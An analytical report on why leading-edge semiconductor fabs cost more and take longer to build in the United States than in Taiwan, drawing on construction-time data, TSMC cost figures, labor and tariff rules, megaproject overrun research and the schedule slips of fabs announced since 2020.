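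In June 2026, a federal judge in Texas narrowed the rule somewhat by striking down three provisions that the Biden administration had added in 2023, including ones that extended prevailing wages to some material suppliers and truck drivers (Phillips, 2026, *Texas judge vacates 3 Biden-era Davis-Bacon provisions*). Associated Builders and Contractors said the decision also stops the government from imposing the rule retroactively on signed contracts. The decision probably doesn't end back pay for projects like the CHIPS fabs, because that obligation comes from an older regulation on construction that starts before federal money arrives.

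The Labor Department told another court in August that it would not revise the 2023 rule any further, according to Construction Executive's *Trump Administration Unfortunately Continues to Defend Biden-Era Davis-Bacon Rule* (2026). Only Congress could repeal the act. A narrower change would be to start the wage rule on the date of the award for fabs already under construction when Congress creates a subsidy. This could remove most of the back pay that Schmidt described. Companies that broke ground later would still owe prevailing wages from the first day.

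## How much more does a fab cost, and how much longer does it take, in the United States?

Building a leading-edge fab in the United States instead of Taiwan adds roughly 15 to 25 percent to its total cost and about 19 months to its schedule, based on figures from the builder Exyte and from TSMC. That added cost is several times what the prevailing-wage rule adds. The building alone costs two to five times as much as in Taiwan, but most of the money goes to machines, which cost about the same in both places.

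### How much longer it takes

The longest record, VerWey's, covers 635 fabs built on new sites. Between 1990 and 2020, fabs in the Americas, most of them in the United States, averaged 736 days from the start of construction to production. The average was 654 days in Taiwan, 620 in South Korea and 584 in Japan. Only Southeast Asia, at 781 days, was slower than the Americas.

Those averages put the Americas less than three months behind Taiwan, but the gap between US and Taiwanese fabs has grown since the 1990s. In that decade, US fabs took 665 days and Taiwanese fabs 610. In the 2010s, US fabs took 918 days and Taiwanese fabs 642, a difference of nine months.

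Exyte's comparison looks far worse for the United States than VerWey's, at 38 months against 19 in Taiwan, but the two sources time different parts of a project. According to Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*, the Taiwanese figure covers the time from permitting and design to handover, when the builder gives the plant to its owner. VerWey excludes early permits but includes the months spent making test wafers.

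| Stage | United States | Taiwan | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exyte, permits and design before construction | 14 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| Exyte, construction | 24 months | 13 months | 11 months |
| VerWey, construction start to production, 1990s | 22 months | 20 months | 2 months |
| VerWey, construction start to production, 2010s | 30 months | 21 months | 9 months |

The sources give fairly consistent estimates for recent fabs, with American construction taking 9 to 11 months longer. Adding six to eight months of test production to Exyte's construction times would give VerWey's totals for the 2010s. Exyte's ratio is larger because it includes permitting, which is also slow in the United States, and omits test production, which seems to take about as long in either country.

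Both sources have weaknesses. Exyte's numbers are a contractor's typical values. For Taiwan, according to TechSpot, Exyte executive Herbert Blaschitz cited a single very large fab that took about 20 months to build for an American company he did not name. VerWey's US average for the 2010s is based on 22 projects, so a few slow ones could have raised it considerably. Fab size doesn't seem to explain the longer US construction times. Taiwan's largest fabs, which can start 100,000 or more wafers a month, took 731 days, and the United States built none that big.

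VerWey blames permitting for part of the American slowdown, but his data are poor evidence for that. US fabs took 253 days longer in the 2010s than in the 1990s. He started counting when construction began, by which time a company should already hold its main permits, so something on the building site must also have changed.

An expected delay costs a chipmaker much less than an unexpected one. If the company knows that a building will take 11 months longer in the United States, it can order its machines to arrive later and avoid paying for idle equipment. The extra 11 months would still cost about $180 million, assuming an average of $2.5 billion tied up in the unfinished building and an 8 percent cost of capital. The company would also start selling chips later, which could cost it far more when demand is strong.

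### Twice as much, or four to five times?

Exyte estimates that a fab costs about twice as much to build in the United States as in Taiwan. TrendForce's *TSMC’s $265B U.S. Bet* (2026) reported that TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, told CNBC in July 2026 that construction costs four to five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan.

Huang had already given the same range on TSMC's earnings call in January 2023, for the "construction cost of building and facilities", according to Xu's *How Much Does Deglobalization Cost*. When an analyst on the call took the range to cover all capital spending, TSMC's head of investor relations corrected him, according to Insider Monkey's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (NYSE:TSM) Q4 2022 Earnings Call Transcript*. Huang's 2026 statement may therefore repeat an estimate from TSMC's first Arizona fab, so it is weak evidence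 about what the later ones cost.

Both multiples apply only to the building. A $20 billion American fab might consist of a $5 billion building and $15 billion of machines. In Taiwan, the same building would cost $2.5 billion by Exyte's estimate and $1 billion to $1.25 billion by TSMC's. The machines would still cost $15 billion, so the whole Taiwanese fab would cost $17.5 billion by Exyte's estimate and about $16 billion by TSMC's. The American fab would therefore cost 14 percent more by Exyte's estimate and 23 to 25 percent more by TSMC's.

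In general, if the building makes up a share *s* of the American fab's cost and costs *k* times as much as in Taiwan, then

$$\text{premium on the whole fab} = \frac{1}{1 - s\,(1 - 1/k)} - 1$$

| Building's share of the US fab's cost | Building costs 2 times as much | 4 times | 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 18% | 19% |
| 25% | 14% | 23% | 25% |
| 30% | 18% | 29% | 32% |
| 40% | 25% | 43% | 47% |

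The extra cost of a US fab depends about as much on the building's share of total cost as on how much more construction costs. The bottom row uses the top of VerWey's range for that share, which is probably too high for a leading-edge fab because its lithography machines are so expensive. Exyte puts overall fab investment about 20 percent higher in the West than in Asia. That agrees with its claim that construction costs twice as much in the West if the building is a third of the Western total. Blaschitz put the building's share slightly lower, at 20 to 30 percent.

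The two multiples still imply very different prices for a Taiwanese building, for several plausible reasons. Exyte was comparing regions in general, while TSMC was comparing its first Arizona fab with sites in Taiwan where its contractors had built similar fabs many times. The cost of the first fab on a new campus may also include infrastructure that later fabs share. And TSMC gave its figure a month before the Department of Commerce invited applications for CHIPS grants, when it had some reason to stress the expense.

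TSMC's multiple has some support, though. According to VerWey, a Taiwanese supplier of specialty gases estimated that building its own factory would cost five to six times as much in the United States as in Taiwan. The multiple may be about four to five for a Taiwanese company's first American project and about two for an experienced builder's typical one.

### From the building to the chip

The percentage premium is smaller still for a wafer, because its cost includes staff, chemicals and electricity as well as a share of the cost of the building and machines, known as depreciation. If depreciation is half the cost of a wafer, a fab that costs 14 to 25 percent more makes each wafer 7 to 12 percent more expensive. Higher operating costs would add to that.

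Published estimates put the premium for TSMC's American-made chips over its Taiwanese ones at 10% for production costs (Zuhair, *TSMC Arizona Facility Production Is Just 10% More Expensive Than Taiwan Facilities*) and 20% for the prices customers pay (The Asia Business Daily, *US-Made TSMC Chips Are 20% More Expensive Than Taiwanese Ones*). Zuhair notes that equipment costs much the same in both countries. The chip designer AMD said it would keep buying the American chips despite the higher price.

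TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of production, is about two-thirds, so a wafer that costs $5,000 to make sells for about $15,000. If making it in Arizona cost 20 percent more, the extra $1,000 would be less than 7 percent of the price.

TSMC's figures for how much its foreign fabs reduce that margin also look reassuring. TSMC (2025) reported a loss of slightly more than one percentage point in the second quarter of that year, mainly because of Arizona. Huang forecast a loss of two to three points in the early stages of the foreign expansion and three to four points later (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

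These numbers are small mainly because TSMC's foreign fabs are a small part of the company. More than 90 percent of its capacity is in Taiwan, according to *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025). If foreign fabs account for 10 percent of sales and lower the company's margin by two points, their own margin must be about 20 points below that of the Taiwanese fabs, for example 48 percent instead of 68. They would then spend 52 cents to make a dollar's worth of chips, over 60 percent more than the 32 cents spent in Taiwan.

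Much of that difference comes from the fabs being new. A fab that has just opened carries the full depreciation of its machines but makes few wafers. Wccftech's *TSMC US Expansion Crushes Chip Margins* puts US depreciation per wafer at four times the Taiwanese level, using the example of an American fab that makes a quarter as many wafers. New production also lowers TSMC's margins in Taiwan. The company expected the newest process it is introducing there to reduce its margin by three to four points in the second half of 2026, though that process supplied only 8 percent of wafer revenue in the third quarter. The same arithmetic implies a margin gap of around 40 points for a process made in Taiwan.

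The guidance is therefore weak evidence of what a mature American fab would cost to run. It also covers Japan and Germany, where TSMC makes or plans to make older kinds of chips. The Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網 reports in *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* (2026) that TSMC charges different prices depending on where it makes a chip. This means customers may already be paying part of the premium.

An older fab gives a better idea of long-run costs. TSMC founded WaferTech in Washington State in 1996 and expected costs comparable to Taiwan's, an expectation that TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, later called "extremely naive". Patel and colleagues report that the company took four years to get operations under control, and that even afterward profit margins on identical products stayed 20 to 25 percent below those in Taiwan. If the Taiwanese margin was 50 percent, WaferTech's costs were 20 to 25 percent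 higher than Taiwan's, or 40 to 50 percent higher if the reported margin gap is in percentage points.

A reasonable guess is that wafers from a mature American fab cost 10 to 25 percent more than wafers made abroad. Wafers from a new fab will cost much more for its first few years, as they would in any country.

### Where the construction premium comes from

Higher wages can't account for the whole premium. Labor makes up an estimated $2.5 billion of the $5 billion American building. If labor were free in Taiwan and everything else cost the same as in the United States, the building would still cost $2.5 billion there. Exyte's estimate for a Taiwanese building is also $2.5 billion, but that includes labor, and TSMC's is at most half that.

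A less extreme assumption is that an hour of construction labor in Taiwan costs a quarter of the American rate and that crews need the same number of hours. The wage gap would then explain about $1.9 billion of the cost difference, which is three-quarters of it by Exyte's estimate or about half by TSMC's. Materials, overheads or differences in hours worked must explain the rest.

Experience probably affects all three. In the talk that Tom's Hardware covered, Blaschitz said Taiwanese builders know the work well enough to need fewer detailed drawings. Most chipmakers hire one firm to design, buy and build everything, but TSMC tenders each package of work separately and deals with the contractors itself. This saves a layer of cost when the contractors have worked on its fabs for a decade, but it is much harder with newcomers. In Arizona, TSMC used three contractors from Taiwan and two from the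 United States.

Supplier networks have a similar effect. A TSMC executive says that in Taiwan the company can get anything it needs within an hour. Most of its raw-material suppliers have not set up in Arizona. TSMC still depends on unfamiliar suppliers after construction ends. It runs its own gas systems in Taiwan but relies on the company Linde in Arizona, where an outage sent impure gas into the fab and ruined millions of dollars' worth of wafers.

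Exyte says that Taiwanese crews build day and night and American crews do not, which helps explain why American fabs take longer. Night shifts would shorten construction only if sites hired more workers, because the job would still take the same number of work hours. If a large fab needs 35 million work hours and each person works 160 hours a month, finishing in 24 months takes about 9,000 workers on average, and finishing in 13 months takes almost 17,000. American sites may lack night shifts largely because they lack the people. In a July 2026 interview with Lee and Blanchard of Reuters, Huang named the number of available construction workers as a physical constraint in Arizona.

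Permits and design account for 8 of the 19 months in Exyte's comparison. Patel and colleagues find that US permitting takes about twice as long as Taiwan's, where the government must decide some requests within a fixed time. A single US project often needs approval from several levels of government. When Samsung wanted to expand in Austin in 2014, it faced simultaneous reviews by the Army Corps of Engineers, the Texas environmental agency and the city.

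Permitting can be faster without weakening limits on pollution. VerWey describes a flexible air permit that let Intel change equipment at an Oregon fab without seeking new approval, as long as total emissions stayed below an agreed level. Intel made 150 to 200 changes under the permit and saved hundreds of business days. The permit applied to an operating fab, but a company adding a second or third building to a campus could benefit from similar advance approval.

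### How much could come from labor rules?

The highest estimate of the prevailing-wage rule's cost was $660 million on a $20 billion fab. In the worst case, a project labor agreement (PLA) would raise the building's cost by 9 percent, adding $450 million. Together, they would account for at most about 44 percent of the construction cost gap using Exyte's estimate of $2.5 billion, and slightly under 30 percent using TSMC's estimate.

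The real share must be much smaller, because both figures are upper estimates. If the wage rule added a more plausible $300 million and a PLA added nothing, labor rules would account for 8 to 12 percent of the construction cost gap, or 1.5 percent of the fab's total cost.

The dates also suggest that the conditions on CHIPS money don't account for a large share of the American premium, so removing them would leave most of it in place. TSMC first gave its four-to-five-times figure before any company had a CHIPS award, so the figure is unlikely to include the cost of the program's conditions. VerWey's data end in 2020, two years before Congress passed the act, and by then US fabs already took nine months longer to build than Taiwanese ones. Some of those US fabs may have used PLAs, but their owners would have chosen to.

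### American materials and steel tariffs

A rule requiring American-made construction materials is a separate cost that private fabs probably do not face. Tariffs on imported steel affect them whether or not they take a subsidy. Counting only steel, both would add little to a fab's cost.

The United States doubled its tariff on most imported steel to 50 percent in June 2025. If all of the roughly $166 million of steel in Exyte's large fab were imported and the supplier passed on the whole tariff, the fab would cost $83 million more, or 1.7 percent of the cost of a $5 billion building and 0.4 percent of the cost of the whole fab. A 25 percent premium for American steel would add about half as much.

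The costs of steel tariffs and domestic content rules can't just be added together, because a company that buys American steel pays no tariff on it. American mills can still charge more when tariffs make imports expensive, and a company bound by a content rule would have to pay that higher price.

Ducts, pipe fittings, pumps and electrical gear matter more than plain steel because a fab building contains so much of them. If these items and the steel cost $1.5 billion in total, a tariff or content rule that raised their prices by 25 percent would add $375 million, or 7.5 percent of the building's cost and just under 2 percent of the fab's. That is slightly more than the plausible cost of the wage rule.

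Tariffs on chipmaking machines would concern a fab owner more than either. A 10 percent tariff on half of the $15 billion of machines would add $750 million to the cost, twice as much as the 25 percent rise in the price of building materials.

### Does the gap shrink with repetition?

TSMC aims to build its later Arizona fabs in about two years each. If that covers construction alone, TSMC would catch up with experienced builders in the United States, where Exyte puts the typical construction time at 24 months. That is still nearly twice as long as in Taiwan.

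TSMC seems to be learning to bring its Arizona fabs into production faster. It held a ceremony for the first tools at its first fab there in December 2022 and began volume production about two years later. According to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), TSMC started moving tools into the second fab in the second half of 2026 and expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of its earlier plan. If it keeps to that date, it will have cut the time from first tools to production roughly in half.

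But other factors may also have sped up the second fab. The first fab was short of qualified installers, and demand for AI chips has since given TSMC a stronger reason to hurry. Its American customers urged it to bring the second fab forward, according to Focus Taiwan.

There is less evidence on costs. In October 2026 TSMC said its foreign fabs would reduce the year's gross margin by nearly two percentage points, at the low end of its July forecast. It credited cost improvements, but also the whole company's growth, which makes any given loss a smaller share of revenue. It still expects the reduction to grow to three or four points as more American fabs open. Huang repeated the 2023 multiple for construction costs, so his figure gives no sign of progress, though he may not have updated it.

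National records are consistent with the idea that builders get faster with practice and slower without it. The number of fabs built on new sites in the United States fell from 55 in the 1990s to 22 in the 2010s, while the average construction time rose by 38 percent. China built 75 in the 2000s and 95 in the 2010s, and its average construction time fell from 747 days to 675. But slow construction could also be the cause of fewer projects, since companies may avoid countries where building takes longer. Taiwan fits the pattern less well, because its average construction time rose and then fell while the number of projects hardly changed.

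TSMC plans 12 fabs and packaging plants on one Arizona campus, which should give builders a good chance to get faster with experience. Building fabs one after another lets a company move the same experienced crews along, so each fab should go faster than the last. Building several at once adds capacity sooner, but the company has to divide those crews and fill the gaps with newcomers. Two fabs on Exyte's American schedule would need about 18,000 workers in total, and Arizona is already short of workers.

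## How often do very large projects overrun, and do fabs fit the pattern?

TSMC's two-year target for its later Arizona fabs is a forecast, and builders of very large projects have a poor forecasting record. In the largest academic database, about half of all projects went over budget, and in most categories more than half of projects finished late. The database has no category for fabs, so a forecaster has to use the record of other projects. On that basis, a company that plans to build its first American fab in 36 months should expect it to take about 43 months, with a one-in-five chance of 58 or more.

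### Overruns by type of project

Researchers usually call a project a megaproject if it costs more than about $1 billion. Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning scholar at Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen, has collected data on large projects since the 1990s. In *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026) describe a database of more than 16,000 projects. For 11,011 of them, they divide the actual cost by the estimate at the final investment decision, after removing inflation. Most of these projects are not megaprojects. Their average value is under $500 million, and almost half are IT projects.

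The table combines their cost figures with schedule figures from Flyvbjerg and Budzier's *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for a Canadian inquiry into a hydroelectric dam. The schedule figures come from an older version of the database, so the columns do not cover exactly the same projects.

| Project type | Mean cost overrun | Share more than 50% over budget | Mean schedule overrun | Share finishing late |
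|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% | 2% | 0% | 22% |
| Wind power | 12% | 7% | 22% | 64% |
| Roads | 15% | 10% | 20% | 71% |
| Fossil-fuel power plants | 18% | 15% | 36% | 76% |
| Oil and gas | 31% | 20% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Rail | 39% | 27% | 48% | 80% |
| Buildings | 58% | 28% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% | 37% | 42% | 80% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% | 65% | 93% |
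| Olympic Games | 157% | 76% | Not reported | Not reported |

Flyvbjerg's best-known statistic is that only 8.5 percent of projects meet both their budget and their schedule. He told the interview site Thought Economics that just 0.5 percent also deliver the benefits their promoters promised. The 8.5 percent is surprisingly low, given that 49 percent of the projects in the 2026 comparison kept to their budgets. For both figures to hold, five out of six of the projects that kept to budget must have finished late, a higher rate than for any project type in the table except nuclear power. The two figures probably come from different samples, since the database has schedule data for fewer projects than cost data.

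A small share of projects accounts for much of the average overrun. *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a strategy+business review of a book by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, reports that 18 percent of IT projects run more than 50 percent over budget, and that those projects overrun by an average of 447 percent. The mean overrun for all IT projects is 73 percent. If both figures describe the same sample, the other 82 percent of projects finished about 9 percent under budget on average.

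Flyvbjerg and colleagues model this tail with a Pareto distribution, in which the share of projects that cost more than *x* times their estimate falls as a power of *x*:

$$\text{share above } x \propto x^{-\alpha}$$

For most project types taken together, the estimated tail exponent α is 0.97. At that value, about half of the projects that cost more than twice their estimate also cost more than four times their estimate, and the fitted distribution has an infinite mean. Real overruns are finite because owners cancel projects or run out of money, but budgeting with averages is still risky because one new extreme overrun can change the average of even a large sample.

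### Privately owned industrial projects

Fabs have more in common with the oil, chemical and mining projects that Edward Merrow studies. Private companies own most of those projects, and the plant has to produce something saleable once construction ends. Merrow founded Independent Project Analysis (IPA), the consultancy that compared union and open-shop labor on industrial projects.

Merrow's standard for success is fairly generous. He told Oil & Gas IQ that he counts a project as successful if its real cost grows by less than 25 percent, it finishes less than a year late, it produces roughly what the owner planned, and it is safe. Even so, Independent Project Analysis' *Edward Merrow Reveals Why Megaprojects Fail in ‘Project Manager’ Magazine Cover Story* (2012) gives a failure rate of 65 percent.

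In an analysis in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, about half of the megaprojects outside oil and gas succeeded, compared with 22 percent of those within it. The failed oil and gas projects cost an average of 33 percent more than planned and took 30 percent longer, and 64 percent of them had serious, lasting production problems. The equivalent problem in a fab would be low yield, which can delay chips even if construction finishes on time.

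Merrow also told Oil & Gas IQ that megaprojects tend to go either quite well or very badly. If fabs follow the same pattern, a forecast of a moderate delay may be right on average but wrong for most individual fabs.

### Why the forecasts are too low

Owners tend to blame overruns on events they did not expect. In 2004, Ontario's power company approved a 10.2-kilometer tunnel at Niagara with a 36-week schedule allowance meant to make on-time completion 90 percent certain. The project finished 42 months late, according to Flyvbjerg and Budzier. The boring machine advanced 6 meters a day through difficult rock instead of the planned 14.5. At those speeds, slow boring accounts for about 32 months of the delay.

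Flyvbjerg and Budzier accept that bad rock and late design changes cause delays, but argue that planners know such things happen and keep underestimating them. They attribute this to planners' optimism about their own plans and to promoters knowingly giving low figures to win approval. They point out that honest errors should produce as many early finishes as late ones and should shrink as planners learn, but 80 percent of the dams they studied finished late, and overruns had not improved in 60 years.

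The lopsided results could occur without bias, because a project with many parallel tasks has to wait for the slowest and can run late even if the estimate for each task is fair. If a fab needs five crews to finish and each has an 80 percent chance of being on time, the chance that all five are on time is only 33 percent, assuming their delays are unrelated. The lack of improvement is stronger evidence of bias, since experienced planners should have learned to allow for the slowest task.

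Planners of public transport projects have told interviewers that they adjusted forecasts to please officials seeking grants, which is direct evidence of strategic understatement. A chipmaker has less reason to deceive itself about a fab it is paying for, but it does have a reason to announce an early opening date publicly, since that can help it win subsidies and customers.

Long projects also have more time to run into trouble. If a recession or other serious shock has a 10 percent chance of occurring each year, a three-year project has a 27 percent chance of encountering one, and a six-year project has a 47 percent chance. Flyvbjerg and Budzier therefore recommend planning slowly and building quickly. Chipmakers often can't plan slowly because they are racing competitors to introduce each new generation of chips.

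### Why repeated designs do better

A modular project consists of repeated units that crews can build and test separately. A mistake in one unit is confined to that unit, and workers can correct it before they build the next. Solar farms are an extreme case, since they repeat the same panel thousands of times. Flyvbjerg's *Four Ways to Scale Up* (2021) describes a school-building program in Nepal that finished several districts within a year and then repeated the process across the country.

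Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested this idea by comparing four modular types of project (solar power, wind power, electricity transmission and pipelines) with the other 19 types. The modular projects overran their budgets by 12 percent on average and the others by 54 percent. About 8 percent of the modular projects ran more than 50 percent over budget, compared with 19 percent of the rest.

The modularity explanation is plausible, but this comparison does little to confirm it. No accepted measure of modularity exists, so the modular group consists of the four project types at the top of a table ranked by overrun. Choosing the group this way made a difference in overruns almost certain. Pipelines also make up 71 percent of the modular group, and their mean overrun of 14 percent is almost the same as the 15 percent for roads, which are in the other group.

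A fab is partly modular. The cleanroom repeats the same structural bays, and hundreds of tools need similar connections. But the connections depend on shared gas, water and exhaust systems, so a fault in one system can stop work across the building.

### Forecasting from past projects

Reference class forecasting uses the outcomes of completed projects to correct the plan for a new one. Flyvbjerg developed it for construction from work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people planning a task pay too little attention to how similar tasks turned out. Flyvbjerg and Budzier set out three steps:

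1. Collect a reference class of similar completed projects, ideally at least 20 to 30.
2. Calculate each project's overrun and sort the results from smallest to largest, to find the share of projects that stayed below any given overrun.
3. Choose how certain the forecast should be, and add the corresponding overrun to the plan.

The calculation in the last step is

$$\text{forecast duration} = \text{planned duration} \times (1 + \text{overrun at the chosen percentile})$$

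A forecaster can adjust the result given hard evidence that the new project is more or less risky than the class. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes a five-step version, in which planners first make their own estimate and then move it toward the class average, moving it further if such estimates have been unreliable in the past.

Suppose a chipmaker's board approves a fab on January 1, 2027, and plans to begin production 36 months later, on January 1, 2030. The UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) has schedule data for 133 rail projects. Like fabs, railways combine heavy construction with electrical systems that must all work before anything can open, though the two are otherwise very different. Half of the rail projects overran their schedules by 20 percent or less. An overrun of 20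 percent would stretch the fab's schedule to 43 months, or early August 2030. Eighty percent of the rail projects overran by 61 percent or less, and an overran of 61 percent would stretch it to 58 months, or about the end of October 2031. If the fab is typical of the class, it has an even chance of starting production by early August 2030 and a one-in-five chance of starting after October 2031.

Other reference classes give different dates. The nuclear figures come from *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019), which combines power plants with waste facilities.

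| Reference class | Projects | Median overrun | Median forecast | 80th-percentile overrun | 80th-percentile forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 112 | 5% | 38 months | 68% | 60 months |
| Roads | 340 | 11% | 40 months | 57% | 57 months |
| Rail | 133 | 20% | 43 months | 61% | 58 months |
| Nuclear | 200 | 40% | 50 months | 104% | 73 months |

The three classes other than nuclear projects differ more at the median than at the 80th percentile. A chipmaker that needs a date it can rely on should plan for almost five years, whichever of those three classes it chooses.

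*Emerge of scaling in project schedules* (2023) gives a mathematical reason to expect such long delays. Because a project ends when its slowest chain of activities ends, its delay depends mostly on the largest delays among those activities. The paper derives the probability that the whole project's delay is at most *z*:

$$G(z) = \exp\left(-(z_c/z)^{1/s}\right)$$

Here *z<sub>c</sub>* sets the typical size of the delay and *s* sets how long the tail is. If delays to individual activities follow a lognormal distribution, as the paper's data suggest, *s* equals 1. The median delay is then 1.44*z<sub>c</sub>* and the 80th percentile is 4.48*z<sub>c</sub>*, so the 80th percentile should be about 3.1 times the median. Rail projects match this ratio almost exactly, with an 80th percentile of 61 percent and a median of 20 percent. Nuclear projects are close, at 2.6 times, but buildings are far off,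 at almost 14 times.

The method works only if the class is large and resembles the new project. The UK government's review cites evidence that the method improved cost forecasts for 420 Turkish buildings, among other examples. Flyvbjerg's consultancy, Oxford Global Projects, wrote that review and sells such forecasts, so it had an interest in finding that the method works.

### What the critics dispute

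Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (2018), attacked Flyvbjerg's early work on transport projects, including its treatment of low estimates as either errors or lies. They think costs grow mainly because projects are complex and change in scope as they develop. Flyvbjerg and 13 co-authors replied just as sharply in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018).

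One disagreement is over which budget to measure overruns from. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui would use the budget when the owner signs the construction contract. Flyvbjerg uses the earlier budget on which the owner decided to build, which usually produces larger overruns. In their reply, Flyvbjerg and colleagues say both are legitimate. The contract budget shows how well the contractor performed, while the earlier one shows how well informed the decision to build was. A government deciding whether to subsidize a fab needs overruns measured from the earlier budget.

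Critics also question which projects enter the database. Flyvbjerg includes every project with data he considers reliable, and he concedes that the sample is probably not representative. He argues that the sample makes projects look better than they are, because well-run organizations keep better records. But some of the data come from auditors, who may be more likely to investigate projects that went wrong, so the bias could be in either direction.

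The sample affects the results. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) reports a mean overrun for rail of 44.7 percent in the original set of 258 transport projects. *Geographical Variation in Project Cost Performance* (2013) reports 34 percent after the set grew to 806 projects, and the figure in the latest version of the set is 39 percent.

*Project delivery performance* (Chapman, 2024) presents a more serious challenge. It examines all 138 major English road schemes completed between 2001 and 2016. The typical scheme cost 2.4 percent more than forecast, and 42 percent of schemes finished on or under budget. In the second half of the period, the typical scheme cost 6 percent less than forecast. Chapman used public data and listed every project, and he points out that outsiders can't check Flyvbjerg's or Merrow's figures in the same way. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say owners often insist on confidentiality.

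Oxford Global Projects found a median overrun of 18 percent on 202 British roads, with about nine in ten over budget. It removed contingency, the money planners set aside for problems, from the estimates before calculating overruns. If the English budgets in Chapman's data included contingency, they would have been easier to meet, which may explain much of the difference. Britain also began requiring planners to correct for optimism in 2003, so the low overruns in Chapman's data may be partly due to reference class forecasting. In either case, adding a standard overrun to a fab schedule that already has a generous allowance would count the same risk twice.

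The dispute over causes matters less for forecasting, because a reference class shows how late similar projects were, whether the planners were optimistic, dishonest or unlucky. Promoters who benefit from an early projected date have no reason to correct it, and *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) acknowledges that reference class forecasting is harder to introduce where political pressure keeps estimates low.

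### Which projects resemble a fab?

Neither Flyvbjerg's nor Merrow's published results include overrun figures for fabs. Flyvbjerg and colleagues list data centers among the project types they still need data on, and the bookseller Blue Cypress Books describes the clients of Merrow's firm as oil, chemical, pharmaceutical and mineral companies. VerWey's record of 635 fabs shows how long each took to build but not how long its owner had planned. Chipmakers and their builders presumably have both planned and actual construction times for their own projects.

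Other industries also lack a proper reference class. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) notes that forecasters have no fleet of completed fusion plants to learn from, so they use other large projects and accept that the risks may differ. By contrast, companies have built hundreds of fabs, and owners could create a reference class by publishing their original schedules.

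Until they do, fossil-fuel power plants are probably the best match in Flyvbjerg's database. Like fabs, they need a great deal of piping and electrical work, and their owners reuse designs and buy expensive machines from a few suppliers. Nuclear plants are too pessimistic a comparison because of their safety licensing. Ordinary buildings have simpler systems, and the UK government's sample of them includes concert halls and museums and goes back to 1851.

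The average fossil-fuel plant overran its schedule by 36 percent, which would add 13 months to a 36-month fab. Merrow's results suggest a shorter average delay of 15 percent, or about five months, assuming that half of industrial megaprojects fail, the failures run 30 percent late, and the rest finish on time. The rail projects in the UK data fall between the two, with an average overrun of 28 percent, or 10 months. Their published percentiles are therefore a reasonable substitute for those of a first American fab, giving a median of 43 months and an 80th percentile of 58.

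A familiar design should help less where the contractor has never built a fab. Once the same crews are building a second or third fab of the same design, wind and solar farms become a better comparison. The mean schedule overrun was 22 percent for wind farms and zero for solar farms, so a reasonable guess for a 36-month plan is an average delay of zero to eight months. That assumes the company keeps its crews together and does not change the design partway through.

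Large percentage overruns are less likely for a fab's total cost than for its schedule. If the building accounted for $5 billion of a $20 billion fab and ran 50 percent over budget, the whole fab would cost 12.5 percent more, assuming the price of the tools did not change.

All these schedule forecasts start from the owner's final decision to build. Companies often announce a fab earlier, when they have done less of the design and may still be negotiating for subsidies. The UK government's review found larger overruns, mainly among the worst projects, when it measured from earlier stages of planning. A fab is therefore likely to miss its first announced production date by more than these percentages suggest.

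## What has happened to the schedules of the fabs announced since 2020?

Most of the large American fabs announced between 2020 and 2022 are late. The typical one is about two years behind its original production date, and Intel's fab in Ohio is at least five years behind. TSMC's first Arizona fab and Texas Instruments' fab in Sherman, Texas, began production in the year their owners had promised. When a fab is late, it is usually because the owner decided to wait, most often for customers. Permits and labor shortages explain a smaller part of the delay.

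### Promised and current dates

A fab's slip is the time between its first announced production date and its actual or currently planned one. Companies often name only a year. In those cases, the table shows no slip if production starts within that year. Otherwise, the slip is measured from the middle of the year, so it can be off by about six months.

| Fab | Announced | First production date given | Date now | Slip in months | Reason given |
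|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | May 2020 | 2024 | Producing since late 2024 | 0 | Too few skilled installers (for a postponement to 2025 that proved unnecessary) |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | December 2022 | 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 | 14 | Uncertainty over federal money, among other reasons |
| TSMC Arizona, third fab | April 2024 | End of the decade | End of the decade | 0 so far | None needed |
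| Samsung Taylor, Texas | November 2021 | 2024 | Early 2027 | 32 | Slow federal money, according to industry media |
| Intel Ohio, first fab | January 2022 | 2025 | 2030 or 2031 | 60 to 72 | Business needs and market demand |
| Intel Fab 62, Arizona | March 2021 | 2024 | Installing tools | 24 or more | Not stated |
| Micron New York, first fab | October 2022 | 2028 | Third quarter of 2030 | 26 | Construction times at other fabs |
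| Micron Idaho, first new fab | September 2022 | 2025, for cleanroom space | Mid-2027, for first wafers | About 24 | Not stated |
| Texas Instruments Sherman, first fab | November 2021 | 2025 | Producing since December 2025 | 0 | None needed |
| GlobalFoundries Malta, New York | July 2021 | None | Not comparable | Not measurable | Waiting for the CHIPS Act |

The sources disagree about some of these dates. Intel first expected its Ohio fab to deliver chips in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Steelwork Advances at Intel's Ohio Site as Fab Operations Target 2030–31* (2026), so the delay is five or six years. The Congressional Research Service puts it at four years because it counts from 2026, which was already a revised date.

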